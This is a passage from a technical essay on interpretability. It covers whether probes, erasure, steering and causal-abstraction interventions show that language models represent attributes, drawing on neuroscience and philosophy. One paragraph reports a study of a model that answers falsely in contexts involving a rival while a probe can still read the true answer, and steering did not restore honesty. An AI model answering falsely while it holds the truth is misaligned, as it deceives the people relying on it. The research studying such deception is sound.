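Linear probes could extract the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including layers 9 to 12, where erasing it did not lower accuracy. By then the information had moved to the verb, mostly through other words. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points, whereas blocking every word's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40.

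Erasing the number at layer 8 did little damage at either position, even though the model must eventually get the number from one of them. This is probably because several positions carry the number at this depth, so the model can recover from losing it at any one of them. Erasing an attribute at a single place can therefore fail to show that the model normally uses the information there.

Giulianelli and colleagues obtained a related result in 2018 on an older type of language model. According to Belinkov, they used a probe for grammatical number to correct the model's activations, which had little effect on its predictions in general but improved them on sentences designed to test agreement.

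### What the brain can read out

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans, and they cannot erase an attribute from a person's visual cortex. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) instead looked for a connection between what a classifier could decode and reaction times. They used scans of 15 people viewing pictures of 92 objects. At each voxel, a small volume of the brain, they trained a linear classifier on the surrounding activity to separate animate from inanimate objects.

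If the brain sorts objects with a similar boundary, objects near it should be ambiguous and take longer to categorise. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore compared each object's distance from the boundary with the time 50 other people took to classify it.

The classifier could separate the two categories at 11,745 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for animate objects at only 6,410 and for inanimate objects at none. In a second dataset, the corresponding counts were 8,824, 2,015 and zero. The share of predictive voxels grew along the ventral stream, the pathway associated with recognising objects. Activity distinguished humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but did not predict how quickly people made that distinction at any of them.

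The method gives correlations, and Grootswagers and colleagues say a positive result shows only that the information is in a form the brain could use. For example, larger or more colourful objects might be both easier to classify and further from the boundary. A negative result does not prove that the brain ignores the information, since the brain may combine activity over larger areas or use the information for another task.

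In *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) applied the method to photographs of scenes. Largely different parts of the visual system predicted behaviour depending on the task. When people had to report the colour of a small cross and ignore the scene, the correlation with the man-made or natural distinction reversed, which suggests that information can interfere with a task that doesn't need it.

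### What can erasure prove?

Amnesic probing assumes that the projection removes the intended attribute and little else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this assumption can be false even when the attribute has its own coordinates and a probe could predict it perfectly from those coordinates alone.

Their illustration has two coordinates, one for a person's profession and one for gender. Suppose a model decides between two professions by the sign of the first coordinate and ignores the second. We train a probe for gender on these six points:

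| (profession, gender) | After erasing gender | Profession answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | wrong |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | right |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | right |
| (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | wrong |

The sign of the second coordinate gives the gender of every point, but many training methods choose the boundary farthest from the nearest points. If a probe uses only the gender coordinate, its boundary is 1 away from them. If it weights both coordinates equally, the distance is about 1.41, because profession and gender happen to agree in the two points nearest the boundary. The trained probe therefore has the direction (1, 1), and projecting it out produces the second column. The model now gets two cases wrong and gives no answer for two others. Where it does give an answer, that answer depends entirely on gender, which the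 model did not use before. A researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real networks. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted attribute never varied, so it could not help them predict the label, and then applied the projection. In one experiment, the classifier detected contradictions and the attribute was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Erasure reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried between these words and contradiction, except zero.

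Part of this problem has no technical solution. If profession predicts gender, any representation that still determines profession also carries some information about gender, so removing all the information about gender must also damage the information about profession. Removing random directions does not control for this, because they have no particular connection with the correlated attribute. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to BERT and retrained its output layer. This restored word prediction for most attributes but not for grammatical relations, so in that case the projection had also removed something else. Another precaution is to balance the probes' training data for known correlated attributes. Kumar and colleagues also recommend first trying an erasure method on a model known not to use the attribute.

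Repeated projection also shortens the vectors, and the later layers were not trained on such vectors. Newer methods reduce this damage. In 2023 a group led by Nora Belrose proved that linear probes can achieve no lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the activations have the same mean for every value of the attribute. Their method, LEACE, equalises these means while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It removes one direction for a yes-or-no attribute, whereas Lasri and colleagues had to remove up to 70 to erase whether nouns were singular or plural.

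Linear erasure leaves non-linear traces. In the square of four points, the two values of the XOR already have the same mean, (½, ½), so LEACE would change nothing, and two ReLU units could still compute the XOR. The effect also appears in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. In 2022, Ravfogel's group extended erasure to certain non-linear probes, but it did not protect against other kinds.

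The rest of the network may also respond to the edit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change had disturbed other circuits, which made the region seem more important than it was. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, which makes that part seem less important than it is.

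### Readable but hard to steer in large language models

Researchers now change an attribute more often than they erase it, usually by steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations. Several recent results are negative. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could read the true answer perfectly from a model that always answered falsely in contexts involving a rival. Adding the probe's direction in small doses, up to 8.6 per cent of the activations' typical length, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per dose.

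*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could detect when language models failed on medical questions, but steering did not correct the failures. The probe's confidence in a case was unrelated to the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, apparently because most of the signal overlapped with computation that the task needs. This does not count as use, which requires the output to change in the way the attribute would lead one to expect.

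A probe may also give most weight to parts of the activations that have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into features from a sparse autoencoder and disabled different sets of them. Disabling features selected for both their alignment with the probe's direction and their level of activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as disabling those selected for alignment alone.

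Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a reason why this happens. For each of the activations' principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another, a linear probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the attribute / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the attribute. Another hardly varies, with variance 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.0001 by chance. Without a penalty the weights are 0.5 and 1, so the meaningless direction gets twice the weight. If λ/n is 1.25, they become about 0.22 and 0.00008.

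They tested this on Llama-2-7B, from which probes can read the birth years of well-known people. Earlier work had shown that the model uses such a direction, so a failed edit would suggest that the probe had missed it, not that the model doesn't use one. Using 8,000 names, they replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model then predicted the second person's decade of birth. They also trained a direction specifically to make such edits succeed.

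| Direction | Variation in birth year left unexplained | Typical error after the edit, in decades |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 7% | 3.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 25% | 2.7 |
| Trained on the edits | 69% | 2.5 |

The error is also 3.7 decades without any edit, so editing with the probe that predicted birth years best had no effect, while the direction with the most influence predicted them worst. The first probe's good fit is partly due to overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues scored the probes on the examples used to train them. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer where they could list every possible input, so there was no sampling error to overfit.

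The negative results on steering should therefore be re-examined. If an edit changes nothing, the model may ignore the attribute, or it may ignore only the direction the probe found while another direction carries the same attribute. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well the edits work rather than by the probe's accuracy. They chose the penalty in the table that way, on the same data, so the 2.7 decades reported there is a best case.

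## Can interventions prove that a model represents an attribute?

Erasure and steering show whether an edit affects a model's output. But Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect can have several explanations, and they advise researchers to state which operation they think the edited part performs and what that would imply. Causal abstraction is a systematic way to do this. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow, looks in the activations for one of the algorithm's intermediate results, and replaces it with the value from another input. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm's would after the same replacement.

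### One swap by hand

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network that follows this algorithm. If every input is 0 or 1, a simplified version needs four hidden units:

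h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

output = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no"

The units h₁ and h₂ are both 0 exactly when the first pair matches, so together they hold B₁. To test this, we run the network on a base input and a source input, and copy the values of h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run.

| | Input | Hidden units | Output |
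|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1, "no" |
| Source | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, "no" |
| Base after the swap | | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0, "yes" |

Each input has one matching pair, so the answer to both is "no". After the swap, B₁ indicates that the first pair is unmatched, and the base input's second pair is also unmatched. The algorithm therefore predicts "yes", and the network now outputs "yes", although it output "no" for both original inputs.

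This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This network's accuracy is 100 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent if the predicted answers were evenly split.

### Searching for the variable

In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own units. When Geiger's group trained a network on hierarchical equality, they could not match B₁ and B₂ to sets of individual units, but they could match them to sets of dimensions after rotating the activation space.

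A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers and reserves some of them for the variable. To make a swap, we apply φ to the base and source activations, copy the reserved numbers from the source to the base, undo φ, and let the network finish its run. If φ is a rotation that reserves one number, the swap changes the base activations r only along a single direction v of length 1:

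r_new = r_base + (v · r_source − v · r_base) v

Distributed alignment search, the group's method, learns the rotation from many pairs of inputs. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts φ so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama and concludes that the model reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition.

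### A unit that nothing reads

Training fits the map to make swaps succeed, so the map itself may carry out part of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for hierarchical equality that shows how. One unit, D₁, is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. Another unit, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, with 1 for "yes", and the output copies D₂. It seems wrong to say that this circuit compares B₁ with B₂.

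Yet under a suitable map every swap succeeds. Let B₁ equal D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. This map is invertible. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so that D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. If we change B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 0, translating back sets D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, because B₂ = 0 means that they differ. The output changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. But the map, not the circuit, computed the new answer from B₁ and wrote it into D₂, the unit that the output copies.

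### Any network and any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a map of this kind exists for any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, as with texts. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, which is the injectivity that holds for almost all transformers. At every layer, each possible answer must be reachable from some activation vector. The network must be large enough to hold every variable in the algorithm separately, with at least one unit per layer to spare. Finally, the network must solve the task.

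A simplified case with one variable and two coordinates shows how the proof works. Every input has its own number, and φ writes that number into both coordinates, so input 7 becomes (7, 7). The first coordinate is reserved for the variable, so a swap from input 12 into input 7 produces (12, 7).

No input produces (12, 7) by itself, so we can choose which activation vector φ pairs it with. We pick one from which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does for this swap. We do the same for every other pair of inputs. There are infinitely many suitable vectors for each answer, so we can give each swap its own and keep φ invertible. For algorithms with several steps, the proof builds such a map layer by layer and uses the spare units to preserve the information that later steps use.

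The finished map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It requires only that the layers after the swap can produce each answer. The theorem does not prove that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what maps of different complexity could learn in practice. They trained a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality and compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were invertible neural networks. Accuracy fell substantially at the third layer with rotations, which might suggest that the network no longer held B₁ and B₂ there, but the drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex map also reached over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

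They then studied indirect object identification, a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Ann and Ben were at the bar. Ben gave a mango to". The right answer is "Ann", the name that occurs only once. The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names in a variable and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

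None of those untrained models can do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. A high score is still possible because the test measures answers after swaps, and the map can move the swapped activations to values that happen to produce the desired answer.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect before training began and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did. Training apparently made the variable easier to reach with a simple map. The eight-layer map's accuracy didn't show this change because it was high from the start.

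The maps were also limited by what they could learn. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copied the first object into its intermediate variable, and all the maps scored about 50 per cent on it. Further tests suggested that the activations did identify the first object and that the non-linear map was too small. On the language task, maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so perfect accuracy on familiar names did not show that a map had found a general variable for their order.

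### The map is a reader too

A powerful alignment map, like a powerful probe, can itself compute the attribute, but it can also write the result back into the activations in a form that the network responds to. Causal evidence therefore doesn't remove the need to limit the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the old dispute about how complex a probe should be also applies to interventions.

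They call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Limiting maps to rotations rules out the lookup table, but could miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, as in an onion code. With any map allowed, they would find that variable, but also any other. Rotations match the model's performance closely, which they suspect is evidence for linear representation, though they say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so the rotations may have learned part of the task.

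*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under corresponding interventions, this does not necessarily identify which part of the network represents each variable.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Even swaps along a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

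h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₃ carries the number. The output does not depend on h₁. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would change the output if it were activated.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we can swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced h₃ with its source value. The swap picked up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changed the output through h₂. If we instead copy h₁ and h₂ in full from the source, we get (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

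Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about which name comes first into the residual stream, where later heads read it. The MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream, then swapped the components along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

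| Swapped part | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

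A loss above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Replacing all the MLP's activations did not weaken the model's preference for the right name, but replacing them along one direction cut that preference by almost half. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which does not contribute to the layer's output, just as h₁ does not contribute to the toy network's output. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected in this way, which gives a search many dimensions in which to find such a direction. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference.

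Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in tests of factual recall. They suggest that this could explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that does not appear to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. Inputs naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, they argue, so a faithful direction may have a disconnected part too. Their example is h₃ in the toy network, the unit that carries the number. Its direction splits into a part the output ignores and a remainder:

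(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Using only the remainder for the swap raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so even h₃ would count as an illusion by this test.

But the result depends on the length of the remainder. The formula for a swap assumes a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes it. However, the direction through the dormant unit also passes when rescaled. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 from h₃. Either way, the test can't single out the dormant pathway in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer lets the "illusory" direction play the role of h₃.

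Wu and colleagues read the 4.2 per cent for GPT-2 as a failure to find the variable at all. They object that preference is a misleading measure, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a loss of about 50 per cent even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual recall experiments for training and testing each direction on a single pair of facts, since such a direction may do no more than "return the source's answer".

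That criticism is strong, but the results for the name order don't depend on those experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the variable in the residual stream, with an accuracy of about 70 per cent, but hardly at all in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names, but disagree about whether the weaker effect in the MLP comes from a real, unused structure or from one that the swap created.

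### Which maps may count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and are willing to permit any map. Even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the network, since it specifies which edits will produce each of the algorithm's predicted effects. If explaining a system only means being able to control it and predict the effect of each change, such a map is a complete explanation.

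However, they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child compares B₁ with B₂, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up or down too, provided the child can tell the two directions apart. If the child instead uses a lookup table built from shapes and faces, we would have no reason to expect this.

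On this view, we should permit only maps that find variables in a form the system itself uses, because only then will new inputs set the variables correctly. Linear maps are a reasonable starting point, though the right class may differ between brains and artificial networks or from task to task. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang's group in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

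This answer explains why the failure on new names matters. It also implies that a perfect score can't establish by itself that a network represents something, because the map that produces the score needs some independent justification. Researchers have begun to place further limits on the maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between two models is not unique, and permits only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector.

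### Parasite features

The most recent challenge concerns linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that an invertible linear map can make a network appear to implement an algorithm by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some attribute and another that steers the output.

Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and outputs "is" when another number, s, is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both. Now define p = g and q = s − 2g. For "man", p is −1 and q is 1. If we copy p from "woman" and keep q at 1, then g becomes 1 and s becomes q + 2p = 3. The model now outputs "are", as if it made verbs plural after feminine subjects. But the model never connects g with s, and the change in s comes only from the map we chose from g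 and s to p and q.

Sutter and colleagues looked for this odd rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. The swaps had strong effects on held-out sentences, although nobody would expect a competent model of English to follow the rule. Success on new examples of the same kind therefore doesn't rule out a spurious variable.

They also studied a more plausible case, the carried digit in addition. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 per cent of two-digit sums correctly. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had not found such a variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible map did.

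Several results suggest that this variable is a parasite. When Sutter and colleagues removed both of its dimensions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two random dimensions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this alone is not decisive. But the signal that separates sums with a carry from those without could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carrying rule would not predict.

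The geometry supports the same conclusion. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. They contrast this with real subject-verb agreement, where activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

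Swapping the carry variable changes the answer by 10, as expected, but it also moves the activations along a direction that changes the answer whether or not there is a carry. The swap shows that the attribute is "used" only if the effect comes from the information about the attribute and not from movement along that direction. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for pure rotations under stricter conditions, so forbidding maps to lengthen vectors would make such pairings harder to build but would not exclude them all.

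## When does a state represent an attribute as such?

Swapping activations can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model does not treat those activations as information about the attribute, as the supposed carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B showed. A state represents an attribute as such only if the model treats the state as information about that attribute and the state can be wrong. The arguments for these requirements come from philosophy and neuroscience, where researchers faced the same problem with brain scans.

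### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often train a classifier on brain activity and conclude from its success that the activity represents what the classifier predicts. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. In its careful form, it treats successful decoding as strong evidence of representation, not as proof. They argue that even this is false. They first reconstruct the best case for it:

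1. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the experimental conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a code, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A state represents what it carries information about, provided the information is in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers work much as the brain does when it decodes its own signals, so their success shows that the format is usable.
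5. Successful decoding is therefore good evidence of representation.

The argument fails at the fourth step. Even if the brain decodes its signals with weighted sums, it need not use the same weighted sum as the classifier. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. The second premise is that representation implies decodability, so it can't justify the conclusion, which requires the converse.

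Successful decoding is weak evidence of representation if decoding also often succeeds in brain regions that don't represent the attribute. Suppose it succeeds in 95 per cent of the regions that represent an attribute and in 80 per cent of those that don't. If we initially thought a region was as likely to represent the attribute as not, a success would raise the probability that it does from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

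This problem has arisen in research on motion. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65 per cent accuracy from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. The classifier probably did better on V1 because responses in the early visual areas have a bias that is absent from V5/MT+. Failure to decode an attribute can also be misleading. Researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in macaque brains, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas represent it strongly.

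Artificial networks avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can record every activation exactly. But their probes are just as prone to use any information that helps them decode, as the accidental XORs in LLaMA-2-13B showed. Decoding can also succeed when the researcher assumes the wrong encoding scheme. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, because the two forms map systematically onto each other.

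A correlation with behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not think it is enough. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether a person sees an illusion, even though later areas may have to reformat the information before it can guide a response. They prefer evidence that ties the geometry of the activity to a psychological model of how people decide, such as a link between reaction times and distance from a classifier's boundary. They do not claim that this evidence is conclusive either.

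### Tree rings and doorbells

The third premise is also open to dispute. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished between carrying information about something and representing it. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) points out that such information requires no cognitive system. If strange weather makes a tree grow two rings in one year, the number of rings no longer matches the tree's age, but only a person who counts the rings to find the age can make a mistake.

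According to Dretske, a state that merely indicates something becomes a representation of it when it acquires the function of indicating it. Feser (2010) illustrates this with a faulty doorbell. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring is a natural sign of an electric current, not of a visitor. We can call it a false alarm only because the bell has the function of announcing visitors.

In animals, learning can supply that function. If a brain state indicates food, and learning connects it to reaching movements for that reason, the state acquires the function of indicating food. It then misrepresents if it occurs without food. Neuroscientists use similar definitions. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), for example, a pattern of activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Training could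 give a unit in an artificial network such a function by strengthening the connections from it because its response to an attribute reduces errors. An accidental XOR does not acquire a function this way, because training did not strengthen any connections to make use of it.

If a state has no function, we can explain away any error by redefining the attribute it represents. Suppose a unit responds to verbs but also to the noun "waltzes". We could say that it represents "verb or the word 'waltzes'", and then it is never wrong. To count its response to the noun as an error, we need a reason to prefer the simpler attribute "verb", for example that the unit helps the model because it responds to verbs.

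Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, although the failure points towards a better theory. Wu objects that learning can give a state this function only in a system that already has the right organisation, so Dretske's account does not explain how representation first arises. Wu also requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. It is debatable whether a training objective chosen by researchers meets this requirement.

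### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. Activations represent an attribute if they meet three conditions:

- **Information:** they carry information about the attribute.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the attribute for some input.

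A state meets the information condition if a probe can use it to predict the attribute well enough on new inputs. Testing the other conditions requires editing the activations. We don't know exactly how the later layers read an attribute, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Linear probes that are no larger than necessary might be suitable. An edit should have the intended effect on every successful probe of this kind, so in practice we would train several and check the effect on each.

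| Intervention | Effect on probes for the attribute | Effect on the output if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Their predictions become less certain. | A good output gets worse. |
| Modify | Their predictions move towards a chosen label. | The output changes as that label would lead one to expect. |
| Correct | Their predictions move towards the true label. | A bad output improves. |

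All these edits must leave almost unchanged what probes for other attributes predict. The output must also change in a way that fits the attribute. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If ablating the subject's grammatical number changes this to 50 per cent each, the model probably used grammatical number. If the model switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, the edit has affected tense instead.

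Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an invented case. A BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences by whether they are grammatical wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activations so that they represent the word as a noun, then checks whether the model gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

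Suppose a probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.9 and "noun", the true label, 0.1. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.47 bits. Ablation might move both probabilities to 0.5, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. A correction might instead raise the probability of "noun" to 0.9, which lowers the surprisal of the true label from 3.32 bits to 0.15.

Ablation could also help BERT with this sentence, because it weakens the wrong information. Harding therefore recommends testing use on inputs that the model handles well, and misrepresentation on inputs it gets wrong. The correction also rules out the attribute "verb or the word 'waltzes'". The word already has that attribute, so there would be nothing to correct and the mistake would be unexplained.

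An improved output is still not conclusive, because the edit might push BERT towards "grammatical" for any sentence. We can test this with a sentence where the same edit should have the opposite effect. In "John waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is the only verb, so reading it as a noun leaves the sentence without a verb. Moving the activations towards "noun" should therefore lower the probability BERT gives to "grammatical". If the probability rises here too, the edit probably affects the output for reasons unrelated to parts of speech.

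Copying activations from another sentence, as in the swaps used to test causal abstraction, does not fully replace the correct intervention. The swap shows what would happen if the model had represented the word as it did in the other sentence. Using it as a substitute assumes that the model represented the word correctly there, but the test is meant to detect cases where the model represents a word incorrectly.

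Experiments can only approximate these conditions, because nobody can train probes for every other attribute. Researchers must choose which attributes to hold constant. Harding suggests including probes for those attributes in the search for an edit and penalizing edits that change the probes' predictions. If two attributes are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

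Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the possibility of misrepresentation helps determine what a state represents, and sees it more as a standard that any theory of representation should meet. The misrepresentation condition is still useful in experiments, because to say which inputs the state would misrepresent, a researcher must say exactly which attribute it is supposed to represent.

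### Red apples and ripe apples

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for representation differently. Let s be the attribute of interest, such as the ripeness of an apple, and r the neural response. With mutual information I and entropy H, they define

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

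Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the attribute explains. Suppose a response has four equally common patterns, two that occur only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones. The response determines ripeness, so the sensitivity is 1. But ripeness accounts for only 1 of the 2 bits of variation in the response, so the specificity is ½.

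These measures can be high for the wrong attribute. Suppose we show someone 100 apples of a variety that usually turns red as it ripens.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 45 | 5 |
| Unripe | 5 | 45 |

Suppose a group of neurons responds to red apples and not to green ones, whether or not they are ripe. A decoder can predict ripeness from this response with 90 per cent accuracy, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.53. If we never recorded the colours, we might conclude that the neurons represent ripeness.

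Two further measures include colour, written n:

conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Conditional sensitivity measures how much information the response carries about ripeness among apples of the same colour. Here it is zero, because all red apples produce one response and all green apples the other. Invariance measures how far the response stays the same when colour changes and ripeness doesn't. It is also zero, because colour explains all the variation in response among equally ripe apples. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety that can be green when ripe, so that the experimenter can vary the two attributes independently.

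These measures reveal little about a whole layer of a language model. If each prompt produces a different activation in the layer, the layer's sensitivity is 1 for every attribute that the prompt determines. If the prompts also have 100 bits of entropy, the layer's specificity to any evenly split yes-or-no attribute is 0.01. The measures are more informative about a part of the layer, such as the activation along one direction.

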